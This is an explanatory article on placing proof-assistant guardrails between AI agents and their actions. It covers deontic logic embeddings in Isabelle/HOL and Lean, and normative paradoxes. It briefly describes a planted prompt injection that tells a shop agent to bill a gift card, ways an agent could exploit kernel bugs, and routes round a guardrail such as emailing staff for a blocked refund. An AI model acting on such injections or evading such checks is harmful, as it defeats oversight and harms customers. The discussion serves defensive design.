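# Can Proof Assistants Check the Normative Reasoning of AI Agents?

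## What a proof assistant checks and where it would sit in an AI agent

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people or machines write proofs in a formal language and a small trusted part of the program checks every step. Mathematicians use proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and Lean to verify theorems, and engineers use them to verify software and hardware. Researchers in logic and machine ethics have proposed placing a proof assistant between an AI agent and the world, so that the agent can act only when a formal check shows that the action complies with explicit norms. Norms are rules that make something obligatory, permitted or forbidden. An AI agent here is a system, now often built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing bookings or moving money.

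In an example from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks an online shop's agent to exchange one item for another at a different price. While handling the order, the agent reads a text in which an attacker has planted an instruction to bill the difference to a particular gift card and a claim that the customer has already approved. The paper introduces a guardrail, a component outside the AI model that allows or blocks the model's proposed actions. The guardrail receives the call that the agent wants to make, facts from the shop's database, and a log of earlier events. It denies the call and returns the reasons, which are that the customer has not confirmed this exchange and that the gift card is not on the customer's account. The planted claim has no effect because the guardrail does not count text in a tool's output as evidence. The agent then asks the customer,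 who confirms on a trusted screen, and the guardrail allows the reissued call.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the shop's rules in Lean and proved that the guardrail returns "allow" only when the written rules permit the call. This gives a narrow guarantee that the agent cannot make a change the written rules forbid, provided that the database facts are accurate and every call with consequences passes through the guardrail.

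A proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from the formal rules, not that those rules match the meaning of the real ones or that the real ones are good. Suppose the shop's policy requires the customer's consent, and a programmer formalizes this as "the customer has sent a message since the agent named the price". The proof assistant would still accept the proofs, and the shop would charge a customer whose message was "wait". It would also accept them if the programmer formalized the policy correctly but the policy itself let the shop charge people for replacing faulty goods.

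### Writing, finding and checking proofs

The trusted part of a proof assistant is its kernel, which checks each step of a proof against the axioms and inference rules of the underlying logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Users do not have to trust the extensive software around the kernel that helps them build proofs, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces, as Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*. They also give a simple example of the limits of this assurance. Suppose someone proves that "mul x y" always equals "mul y x". If the definition of "mul" does not describe multiplication, the proof shows nothing about multiplication, even though it is valid.

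Finding a proof may take ingenuity, luck and a lot of computing, but checking one is mechanical. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents worked for about eleven days on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and finished with 29,511 theorems in some 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a separate effort to formalise the theorem, then compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool over it, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports. He did not need to trust Claude or know how it had found the argument. Checking can still be slow when a proof is enormous. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked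 Proof?*, needed 52 hours on a 20-core machine to compile the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which consists of 175,187 machine-written files.

This asymmetry is much of the reason to use a proof assistant in an AI agent. A language model that nobody fully trusts can search for a proof, and a small program that people have examined closely can check it.

Several kinds of program can do the searching in place of a language model or human. An automated prover looks for a proof without guidance and may run out of time. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether a set of conditions can all hold together, including conditions that mix yes-or-no facts with things like arithmetic. If a customer with a spending limit of 100 euros has already spent 60 and the minimum order is 50, the solver would report that no permissible order exists. A model finder searches for a situation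 in which given statements are all true, or for one in which a claimed consequence fails, called a countermodel. In Isabelle/HOL, the Sledgehammer tool passes a goal to outside provers and SMT solvers, and the model finder Nitpick looks for countermodels. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) preferred Isabelle/HOL to Lean and similar systems for their work on norms because it automates so much of the proving.

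If a prover finds no proof within twenty seconds, the question remains open, but a countermodel settles it by showing that the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a model finder checking whether the shop's rules permit a certain charge might return a situation in which every rule holds and the charge is still impermissible, perhaps because the customer confirmed a different order. The designer can then see which fact is missing. If neither a proof nor a countermodel turns up in time, the guardrail still has to do something, and a cautious design blocks the action.

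### Statements about duty, knowledge and time

Much of mathematics needs only statements that are true or false of some objects, but rules for agents often also involve obligation, knowledge or time. "The agent must refund the returned item" is a deontic statement, meaning that it is about obligation, permission or prohibition. Logicians write *O p* for "it is obligatory that p" and *P p* for "it is permitted that p", and in the simplest systems they define "p is forbidden" as "it is obligatory that not p". "The agent knows that the customer has confirmed" is an epistemic statement, which is about what somebody knows or believes. "The customer confirmed at some point before the charge" is a temporal statement.

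In all of these, the truth of the inner sentence does not settle the truth of the whole. The agent's duty to refund the item stands whether or not the agent refunds it. The customer may have confirmed without the agent knowing. A customer who is not confirming anything now may have done so an hour ago. Logicians therefore treat "it is obligatory that", "the agent knows that" and "at some earlier time" as operators, expressions that take a whole sentence and form a new one. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Benzmüller and colleagues see it as an advantage of the usual approach to deontic logic that epistemic and temporal operators are easy to add. An ordinary business rule may need all three kinds of operator, for example "the agent must not charge the card unless it knows that the customer has confirmed since the last change of price".

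A guardrail does not always need an obligation operator, though. In the shop example, each rule is a condition on a tool call, and the guardrail only has to check whether that condition holds. It does use temporal operators, including one for "a matching event occurred earlier". The operator *O* is needed to reason about the duties themselves, for instance to find out whether one duty follows from another or what the agent owes the customer after breaking a rule.

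### A separate reasoner between plan and action

In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed using mechanically checked proofs in a deontic logic to establish whether a robot's action is permissible or obligatory. They worked through an example in the proof system Athena and suggested that the proofs, translated into English, could explain the robot's choices.

A year later Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, generalised the proposal. Human overseers choose an ethical code and a logic to express it in, and every meaningful action of the robot then requires a proof that it is at least permissible. The premises come from three places. There is the formalised code, call it C, which for a hospital would classify medical procedures as permitted, forbidden or obligatory in a given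 context. There are facts about the particular setting, D, such as the floor plan. And there are general truths, G, for example that if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, the first is later than the third. With "⊢" for "proves", the robot may perform action *a* only if

C ∪ D ∪ G ⊢ permissible(*a*).

Benzmüller and colleagues divide this work between two components. The planner suggests actions. The other component, which they call the ethical reasoner, takes in each suggestion along with relevant data and a set of explicit ethical and legal theories. It judges whether the action is acceptable and explains why, and the system waits for that judgement before executing the action, at least when the action is critical. They mention a smart home that processes personal data around the clock and would have to check its actions against data-protection law. The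 planner can be a neural network or a conventional program, because the scheme doesn't depend on how it arrives at its suggestions. They intend the ethical reasoner as a further layer of control over a planner that ideally already has sound ethical competence of its own.

The article proposes a design and provides a workbench for testing logics and encodings of rules. In its case studies, people run these tests in Isabelle/HOL, and no agent uses the results. The case studies show that one can state and query such theories with existing tools, but not that the design works in a running system.

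Developers also have to choose when the proving happens. Bringsjord and colleagues want a proof for each action. When developers build the policy for the shop's guardrail, the kernel checks that the decision program is faithful to the meaning of the policy language. After that, the program runs without further proving. Both arrangements can be described as "a proof assistant checks the agent", but only the per-action version involves searching for a proof while the customer waits.

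### Actions, arguments and rule sets

People who speak of checking an agent's normative reasoning may have any of three jobs in mind.

Checking an action means determining whether the rules allow it, given the facts of the case. The shop's guardrail and the ethical reasoner both do this. The check does not depend on how the agent came to propose the action.

Checking an argument means verifying that each step in the agent's stated case for an action follows from the ones before (for example, "the item arrived broken, broken items qualify for a free exchange, so I may waive the difference"). An agent can give a bad argument for a permissible action, or a valid argument from a false premise. For such cases, *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. This split needs enforcing, because an agent that writes both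 the proof and the statement it proves could prove something subtly different from what its overseers wanted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and prescribes a tool called comparator for them. A trusted party writes the statement without a proof, and the other side submits a proof. The tool then confirms that the two statements match down to the definitions they use, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that every configured kernel accepts it. To apply this to norms, somebody other than the agent must write the statement "this action is permissible under these rules, given these facts".

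Even then, the overseers may learn less about the agent than they hoped. Schiller examined the Riemann hypothesis proof because of a dispute that began when a critic found that a supposedly geometrical condition used on the way to the theorem was defined so that it was always true. Schiller confirmed the finding but denied that it left the theorem unproved, because a derivation that a sound kernel accepts is valid whether or not its intermediate steps mean anything. That is enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem holds. But a valid proof that an agent may waive a fee could have no connection with the considerations that moved the agent, which is a real limitation for someone who wants to know why it decided to waive the fee.

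The third job is to check, before any agent acts, whether the rules contradict each other or imply an obligation that nobody intended. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a checker working from contradictory rules could prove any action permissible. Benzmüller and colleagues list three basic questions a normative reasoner should answer: whether an action complies, whether an obligation follows, and whether the norms are consistent. They pair each question with an analysis of what went wrong if the answer is no. Model finders are good at establishing consistency, because one situation in which all the norms hold is enough, and at showing why an action fails to comply or an obligation fails to follow. The remaining tasks generally call for provers. Of the jobs described here, checking the rules most resembles what proof assistants already do in mathematics.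 People do it without time pressure, and they can change the rules when a result surprises them.

### What a guarantee depends on

A check on an agent's actions can guarantee something about the world only if the rules are correct, the facts are true, the checker is sound, and the agent cannot bypass it.

Getting the rules right is harder here than in mathematics. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and Schiller's list for the Riemann hypothesis has three entries, all standard axioms used throughout Lean's mathematical library. A proof that a charge is permissible also needs premises such as "customers must confirm exchanges", which no library can supply. Somebody has to write them down, either as axioms or as conditions in a definition. The manual warns that a theorem using custom axioms is valid only relative to them, and this applies to practically everything an ethical reasoner would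 prove. The record of proof assistants in mathematics is evidence about how well they check proofs, but hardly any evidence about whether the premises of an ethical proof are correct.

Whether the facts are true depends on databases, sensors and descriptions. If the shop's records list the wrong owner for a gift card, the guardrail will allow a charge to a stranger's card. The description of the action matters just as much, because a tool labeled "update order" that also triggers a payment will pass any rule that mentions only payments.

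Soundness of the checker is the condition that proof assistants come closest to meeting, but Lean failed to meet it twice in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) followed six days later with a fix for a bug that Ramana Kumar had found, which worked even against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this second bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate flaw in nanoda. The developers fixed the bugs quickly. A presentation by Lean (2026) argues for having many independently written kernels because disagreements between two of them expose errors that neither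 would catch alone.

Such bugs are a serious concern when the agent submits its own proofs, because a capable model might find and exploit a new one. In the shop, the agent never writes Lean. It sends an ordinary tool call, which the guardrail treats as untrusted data, so the agent has no obvious way to exploit such a bug.

The last condition concerns the surrounding system more than the logic. An agent that can run general commands on the shop's server could edit the order table directly, and one that can send email could ask an employee to issue the refund that the guardrail blocked. Closing these routes requires ordinary security engineering, because proving theorems about the rules does not block them.

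A gate that checks proposed actions also doesn't make an agent do what it ought to do. An agent that never proposes the refund it owes will pass every check. Bringsjord and colleagues asked for proofs that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform all the relevant obligatory ones, barring ties and conflicts. Such a gate addresses only the first requirement.

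## How obligations are written into a proof assistant

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in notion of obligation. Its language, higher-order logic, has truth values, functions, the usual connectives, and quantifiers that can range over properties and functions as well as individuals. To reason about duties in Isabelle, a user must first define "it is obligatory that" in those terms, which logicians usually do with possible worlds.

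A possible world is a complete way that things could be. In one world, the shop's customer confirms the exchange and the agent bills the right card. In another, the agent bills a stranger's gift card. "The customer has confirmed" is true in some worlds and false in others, and the logics below represent the sentence only by the set of worlds where it is true.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, the simplest modal logic of obligation, adds a relation between worlds. R w v means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w, so that in v everybody fulfils the duties in force in w. O p ("p is obligatory") is true in w if p is true in every world that is ideal from the standpoint of w. Something is permitted if it is not forbidden, that is, if its negation is not obligatory (P p = ¬O ¬p). If p is permitted, it is therefore true in at least one ideal world.

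Benzmüller and colleagues present the logic as ordinary propositional logic with two more axioms and one more rule:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that any refund comes with a receipt, and there ought to be a refund, then there ought to be a receipt.
- **D:** ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** from a proof of p, infer O p. Every logical truth is obligatory, including "the agent refunds the item or it doesn't", which is odd but harmless.

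D holds if every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it. If some world had none, "p is true in every ideal world" would be trivially true there for any p, so p and not-p would both be obligatory, which D rules out.

Under this definition of permission, every action is either permitted or forbidden within a single model. But if the shop's rules never mention gift wrapping, some models of those rules permit it and others forbid it, so a prover can derive neither. The logic doesn't settle whether a guardrail should require a proof of permission, which would block gift wrapping, or block only what is provably forbidden, which would allow it.

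Standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into ideal and not ideal, so it cannot express that one flawed outcome is less bad than another. In a data-protection example from Benzmüller and colleagues, a single unlawful use of data made the encoded rules contradictory.

### Shallow and deep embeddings

A shallow embedding defines the operators of one logic by expressing their meaning in another. To embed standard deontic logic in Isabelle, the user declares a type of worlds and treats a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values. For example, "Refunded" becomes the function that returns "true" for exactly the worlds in which the agent refunds the item. Each operator takes one or more of these functions and returns a new one. In the table, "λw. …" stands for the function that takes a world w and returns whatever follows the dot.

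| Deontic expression | Definition in higher-order logic | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | λw. ¬(φ w) | φ is false in w |
| φ ∧ ψ | λw. φ w ∧ ψ w | both are true in w |
| φ → ψ | λw. φ w → ψ w | if φ is true in w, so is ψ |
| O φ | λw. ∀v. R w v → φ v | φ is true in every world ideal from w |

A formula is valid if it is true in all worlds, ∀w. φ w. The user can also name one world as the actual one and assert facts about it alone. For example, the user would assert the shop's rules for every world, but "this customer has confirmed" only for the actual one.

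Everything else follows by unfolding definitions. K and necessitation need no further assumption. For D, the user adds that every world has an ideal one, ∀w. ∃v. R w v. The axiom then unfolds to

∀w. ¬((∀v. R w v → p v) ∧ (∀v. R w v → ¬p v)).

The proof takes any w and some v that is ideal from the standpoint of w. If both halves held, p would be both true and false in v. This is an ordinary problem in higher-order logic, and the provers that Sledgehammer calls can solve it without treating it as a problem about duty. Isabelle hides the unfolding, so the user can keep writing formulas with O.

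A deep embedding keeps each formula as an object. The user declares a datatype whose members are formula trees (an atom, the negation of a formula, and so on) and writes a recursive function that computes whether a tree is true in a given world of a given model. The user can then prove things about the language, such as that substituting one variable for another preserves truth. A shallow embedding doesn't allow such proofs because it keeps no record of how a formula was built. But proofs in a deep embedding often need induction over formula trees, which automated provers handle badly.

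*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) compares the embeddings on 38 true statements of a simple modal logic. Sledgehammer found proofs for 36 with a light shallow embedding like the one above, 34 with a heavier shallow embedding in which every formula takes the whole model as extra arguments, and 33 with a deep embedding. The gap is small, and Benzmüller warns that such easy examples are not conclusive. For each embedding, Isabelle failed to rebuild two to four of the outside provers' proofs with its own trusted methods. A guardrail that relies on the kernel would have to treat those cases as unproved.

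### System E: obligation under a condition

Most real duties have conditions, and dyadic deontic logics take conditional obligation as their basic notion. In the logician Lennart Åqvist's system E, ○(A/B) means "A is obligatory, given B". Its models replace the set of ideal worlds with a betterness relation, where v ⪰ x means v is at least as good as x. ○(A/B) is true if A holds in all the best worlds where B holds, and A is permitted given B if A holds in at least one of those worlds. An unconditional obligation is one whose condition is always true.

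"Best" needs a definition. Benzmüller and colleagues count a B-world as best if it is at least as good as every B-world, and the translation into higher-order logic follows that wording closely:

opt(B) := λv. B v ∧ (∀x. B x → v ⪰ x)

○(A/B) := λw. ∀v. opt(B) v → A v

The complete Isabelle file, with connectives and quantifiers, is about 30 lines long. It introduces the symbol ⪰ without specifying which worlds are better than which, so users can state obligations without ranking worlds. The provers then look for what is true under every ranking that fits the obligations, and the model finder looks for a single ranking that fits them.

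Suppose an item for exchange arrived either broken or intact, and the agent either charges the price difference or does not. This gives four worlds, which the table lists from best to worst. Each world is at least as good as itself and every world below it.

| World | Item | Agent charges the difference |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | intact | yes |
| w2 | broken | no |
| w3 | intact | no |
| w4 | broken | yes |

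The item is broken in worlds w2 and w4, so these are the worlds to compare when evaluating "given that the item is broken, the agent ought not to charge". World w2 is at least as good as both, so it belongs to opt(broken), but w4 is not at least as good as w2, so it doesn't. The only best broken-item world is therefore w2, where the agent doesn't charge, and the obligation holds. It holds in all four worlds because the definition's truth value doesn't depend on the variable w.

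The best world overall is w1, so the agent also ought, unconditionally, to charge. The two obligations coexist because an obligation in system E does not automatically still hold when someone adds a condition. The ranking also makes it obligatory that items arrive intact, because the item is intact in w1. That is a reasonable thing to want, but nobody intended to write it as a rule for the agent.

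### What faithfulness guarantees

Benzmüller and colleagues rely on a faithfulness theorem to show that the definition typed into Isabelle captures system E. By this theorem, a formula of system E is true in every world of every preference model if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Valid here means true in all Henkin models, a broad class for which complete proof systems exist. Isabelle therefore cannot prove a translated formula that is not a law of system E, and every law of system E has a valid translation.

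The theorem does not guarantee that a prover will find a given proof in reasonable time. It also does not show whether system E is a good account of obligation, or whether ○(¬charge/broken) is what the shop's policy means. It covers only the propositional language of system E, whereas the Isabelle file adds quantifiers. Because people proved the theorem on paper, the file could still contain an error that the paper version doesn't. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend benchmark tests as a further check.

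More recent work proves part of the argument in the proof assistant. Benzmüller defined deep and shallow embeddings of propositional modal logic in one Isabelle development, along with a translation between them, and proved by induction in Isabelle that each formula is true in the same circumstances under both. The deep embedding follows the textbook definition nearly line for line, so a reader can check it against the textbook by eye.

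Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) extended the method to quantifiers over individuals in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, which was considerably harder. The light embedding reaches individuals through variables numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, but a model may contain more individuals than there are natural numbers. They therefore had to formalise a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which every such model contains a countable part where the same formulas hold. Neither development covers system E, whose faithfulness still rests on the paper proof.

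### LogiKEy and the case for one host

Benzmüller and colleagues call their method LogiKEy, for logic and knowledge engineering. It has three layers, all inside higher-order logic:

- The bottom layer contains logics and combinations of logics, such as system E. For each one, the developer chooses a semantics, embeds it, tests it with provers and model finders, and establishes faithfulness.
- The middle layer contains ethical and legal theories written in those logics, such as a data-protection regulation or a moral principle. The developer decides which concepts, quantifiers and kinds of operator the theory needs, and checks repeatedly for contradictions and unwanted consequences.
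- The top layer contains applications, in which a component that governs an agent uses a theory from the middle layer.

Developers working on a higher layer may have to revise a lower one. If a traffic code needs a notion of time that the logic lacks, they add it to the logic. If a theory implies something absurd, the fault may lie in the theory or in the logic, and they can change either.

With one host, a user can try the same rules in several deontic logics under comparable conditions, combine obligation with knowledge or time, and benefit whenever somebody improves the general-purpose provers. The alternative is to write a dedicated prover for each deontic logic. Benzmüller and colleagues object that this is slow and requires expertise, and that nobody yet knows which deontic logic is best.

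Changing the logic can take little work. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) embeds a rival system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that has no betterness ranking. Instead, a function called *ob* assigns to each context the set of propositions that are obligatory in it, subject to five conditions (one is that a contradiction is never obligatory). "A is obligatory given B" is written *ob* B A. Propositions are still functions from worlds to truth values, so much of the file stays the same. *Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami, 2020) collects Isabelle versions of standard deontic logic, system E, the Carmo and Jones system, and input/output logics, which derive duties from an explicit list of norms.

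Higher-order logic provides this flexibility but is undecidable, so a search may never end, although many individual problems remain easy. The tools are quick on small problems. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) reports that Isabelle worked through its file on system E and its extensions in under two minutes on a machine with 8 GB of memory. In that time, Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels, and Sledgehammer proved 34 formulas and six links between properties of betterness. These statements are short and abstract, unlike a shop's rulebook, and the paper leaves a comparison with dedicated provers to future work. There is therefore a strong case that a single host is convenient, but little evidence about its speed.

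### Same sentences, different verdicts

The choice of logic matters partly because reasonable choices disagree, even within the family of system E. In the broken item example, if the people who ranked the outcomes never compared w2 (no charge) with w4 (charge), then neither is at least as good as the other. Parent and Benzmüller study three rules for evaluating a conditional obligation, and each gives a different answer in this case.

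- The **opt rule**, used above, requires a best world to be at least as good as all its competitors. Neither w2 nor w4 is, so there are no best broken-item worlds, and any statement whatever is true of all of them. Given a broken item, the agent ought to charge, ought not to charge, and ought to do anything else one cares to name.
- The **max rule** requires only that no competitor be strictly better. Both worlds now count as best. The agent has no duty either way and may do as it likes.
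- **Lewis's rule**, from the philosopher David Lewis, makes A obligatory given B if there are no B-worlds, or if some world has both A and B and every B-world at least as good as it is also an A-world. It yields a duty to charge and a duty not to charge, but no duty to do unrelated things.

A proof assistant would certify each of these answers under the corresponding definition. The three rules are guaranteed to agree only under further assumptions. Sledgehammer confirmed that they agree when betterness is transitive, any two worlds are comparable (totality), and every condition that is true somewhere has at least one best world.

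Transitivity means that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Adding this requirement can create new obligations. Suppose that, given a broken item, the agent must apologise and may offer a discount. Under the opt rule, transitivity implies that the agent must still apologise after offering the discount, and the same holds for every case of this form. By contrast, requiring every world to be at least as good as itself, or any two worlds to be comparable, adds no new laws to the basic system E.

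### The mere addition paradox

Parent and Benzmüller's main case study is an argument from population ethics by Derek Parfit. In population A, everybody has a very good life. Population A+ consists of the same number of equally happy people plus a further group whose lives are somewhat worse but still worth living. Population B is as large as A+, and everybody in it has the same quality of life, slightly above the average of A+ but below that of A. Three judgements seem plausible:

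1. A is better than B.
2. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
3. B is better than A+, because it has a higher average and is more equal.

If "better than" is transitive, these judgements cannot all be true. The last two imply that B is better than A, because B is better than something at least as good as A. People who give up the first judgement can repeat the reasoning until they prefer an enormous population of lives barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity instead.

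To test this proposal, Parent and Benzmüller translated comparisons into statements about obligation. "X is at least as good as Y" becomes "X is permitted, given X or Y". "X is better than Y" becomes "X is permitted and Y is forbidden, given X or Y". They then used Isabelle to check whether the three sentences can be true together, varying the evaluation rule and the assumptions about betterness between worlds.

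| Assumption about betterness | Opt rule | Max rule | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| No cycles of strict betterness | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Strict betterness is transitive | consistent | inconsistent if worlds are finite in number | consistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitivity | inconsistent | inconsistent if worlds are finite in number | inconsistent |
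| Transitivity and totality | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

In an interval order, "equally good" need not carry over along a chain. For example, adding one grain of sugar to coffee doesn't change how it tastes, but adding a hundred does. This natural way of relaxing transitivity is not enough to dissolve the paradox.

With no assumptions and the opt rule, Nitpick returned a model with three worlds that can be checked by hand. In it, i3 is strictly better than i1, i1 is strictly better than i2, and i2 and i3 are equally good. Population B exists in i1, A+ in i2, and A in both i2 and i3. Between A and B, the only best world is i3, so A is better than B. Between A+ and A, i2 and i3 are tied for best, so A+ is at least as good as A. Between B and A+, the only best world is i1, so B is better than A+. The encoding doesn't state that the populations exclude each other, and in this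 model i2 contains both A and A+. The omission is harmless here, since removing A from i2 leaves all three judgements true.

The model has no cycle of strict betterness, so it also shows that one can escape the paradox while keeping some constraints on betterness. Parent and Benzmüller think others have overlooked this option of weakening transitivity but keeping the part that rules out such cycles. They say in their summary that keeping strict betterness transitive would also avoid the paradox under any of the three rules, but their table lists an exception for the max rule with finitely many worlds.

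A short argument explains the exception. Under the max rule, the second judgement implies that there is an A+-world with no better A-world or A+-world. The third implies that some world is better than this one, and it must be a B-world. The first implies that this B-world is not among the best worlds with A or B, so some other world with A or B is better still. That world cannot be an A-world, because by transitivity it would also be better than the original A+-world. It must be another B-world, and the same reasoning applies to it, so the chain never ends. With finitely many worlds, the chain would have to return to an earlier member, which the transitivity of strict betterness forbids.

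Parent and Benzmüller proved this general result by hand, as Isabelle did not find it. Sledgehammer proved the inconsistency for up to seven worlds and ran out of time beyond that, and Nitpick searches only finite models, so it could not have found an infinite one. From the tools alone, they might have concluded that the sentences are inconsistent under transitivity and the max rule, but an infinite series of ever better worlds can make them all true. They consider this solution questionable because a condition may then have no best worlds, and the max rule makes everything obligatory given such a condition.

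## Broken duties, conflicting norms and exceptions

Some rules apply only when someone has broken another rule. For example, a shop that charges the wrong card must return the money. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to how badly simple deontic logics handle them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* surveys five families of proposed solutions. A guardrail has to handle these obligations because an agent or its owner will eventually break a rule, and the guardrail must then determine what the agent may do next.

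### One unlawful use of data

Benzmüller and colleagues test their logics on an example from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has three norms and one fact:

- **Lawfulness:** a company must process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
- **Erasure:** if the company has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase the data without delay.
- **Retention:** if the company processes the data lawfully, it must keep the data, perhaps because of a contract with the customer.
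- **Fact:** the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

Lawfulness and erasure come from the GDPR, and retention from another rule that applies alongside it. Most people would readily conclude that the company did wrong and must now erase Peter's data.

In standard deontic logic, where O p means that p is true in every ideal world, the Isabelle file reduces to the formulas below. The file also requires that the GDPR prot
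ects the data, but this is true of Peter's data in every world, so it does not affect the argument.

| Norm or fact | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | O lawful |
| Erasure | ¬lawful → O erase |
| Retention | O(lawful → ¬erase) |
| Fact | ¬lawful, in the actual world |

These formulas contradict each other:

1. By the lawfulness norm, the company processes the data lawfully in every ideal world.
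2. By the retention norm, it keeps the data in every ideal world where it processes the data lawfully. That is all of them, so O ¬erase.
3. In the actual world it has processed the data unlawfully, so the erasure norm gives O erase.
4. By axiom D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, but erasing the data is now both.

Nitpick found no model of the formulas, and Metis, a prover inside Isabelle, derived a contradiction from them within a few milliseconds. Benzmüller and colleagues then used Isabelle to prove that the company has an obligation to kill Mary, a bystander whom none of the norms mention.

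The proof about Mary doesn't use axiom D, so it doesn't depend on the contradiction, although a contradiction would also entail this result because it entails everything. Without D, the first three steps still imply that the company both erases and keeps the data in every ideal world. No world is like that, so there are no ideal worlds, and it is trivially true that the company kills Mary in all of them. A developer who removed D from the logic would get rid of the contradiction but not the duty to kill Mary. A model finder would then report that the rules are consistent.

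With D, a guardrail that requires a proof of permission would allow every action. Without D, every action is both obligatory and forbidden, so the same guardrail would block every action, but an agent that does whatever is provably obligatory could do anything.

A developer may not notice the problem before deployment. Without the fact about Peter's data, the three norms are consistent, because they can all hold if the company obeys the law. They even imply that the company obeys the law, since assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. This is a sign of a bad encoding, because norms should not prove facts about how people behave. To detect it, the developer can use the model finder to search, for each duty, for a situation in which somebody violates the duty and all the norms still hold.

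Checking consistency again at run time, when the facts are known, also helps. In the system from *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), a language model translates arguments into Isabelle, and the premises must pass a consistency check before the provers attempt the conclusion. That check would stop the proof about Mary in standard deontic logic, but not in the version without D.

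### The same rules in system E

System E avoids the collapse because it ranks worlds, which *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) argues is what contrary-to-duty rules require. Benzmüller and colleagues write the three norms as conditional obligations:

- ○(lawful / protected)
- ○(erase / protected ∧ ¬lawful)
- ○(¬erase / protected ∧ lawful)

All three hold if the best worlds are those where the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it, the next best are those where it processes the data unlawfully and erases it, and the other combinations rank lowest. Nitpick found a model. The provers timed out without deriving a contradiction, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. Benzmüller and colleagues take this as evidence that a machine can reason about violations at run time.

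However, their file doesn't ask whether the company must erase Peter's data, which is what the company needs to know. The unconditional obligation ○erase does not follow in system E. An unconditional obligation depends on the best worlds overall, and in those the company never broke the law. The axioms of system E even yield the opposite obligation:

1. By the retention norm, given protected and lawfully processed data, the company ought not to erase. One of the axioms lets part of the condition move into the obligation. Given protected data, it ought to be that if the processing is lawful, the company does not erase.
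2. By the lawfulness norm, given protected data, the processing ought to be lawful.
3. The system's counterpart of axiom K combines these. Given protected data, the company ought not to erase.
4. Peter's data is protected in every world, so the condition makes no difference, and ○¬erase.

If a guardrail checked whether erasing Peter's data is forbidden, it would get a valid proof that the erasure is forbidden. It would then stop the company from doing what the GDPR requires.

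### From a conditional rule to a present duty

Concluding that the company must now erase the data requires factual detachment, the principle that if B is obligatory given A, and A is true, then B is obligatory. System E instead has deontic detachment, by which B is obligatory if it is obligatory given A and A is obligatory. The proof of ○¬erase is an example, because lawful processing is obligatory and keeping the data is obligatory given lawful processing. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer note that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both principles. In the data example, deontic detachment produces a duty to keep the data, while factual detachment produces a duty to erase it.

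A guardrail could stay within system E and derive what the company ought to do given that it has processed protected data unlawfully. The erasure norm directly requires the company to erase the data. But somebody has to choose which facts go into the condition. In system E, everything is obligatory given itself, so if the condition includes the fact that the data is still on the company's servers, it follows that the data ought to be there.

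For the same reason, the original duty disappears once the condition includes the violation. In system E, given that the company processed the data unlawfully, it "ought" to have done so. Parent and van der Torre (2017) object in *Detachment in Normative Systems* that a logic should be able to represent violations, because a speeding driver is still obliged to obey the speed limit. A guardrail using system E would have to detect the violation separately, by comparing the unconditional duty with what happened.

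The condition should contain only what nobody can change any more. Carmo and Jones build this into their logic, which Benzmüller and colleagues embedded in full in Isabelle in 2018. Each world has a set of potential versions, covering what could have happened, and a smaller set of actual versions, covering what is still open. An ideal obligation (Carmo and Jones call it primary) is whatever the function *ob* makes obligatory in the potential versions, and an actual obligation is whatever it makes obligatory in the actual versions. In both cases, the set must include a world where the obligation is unfulfilled, because nobody has a duty to bring about the inevitable.

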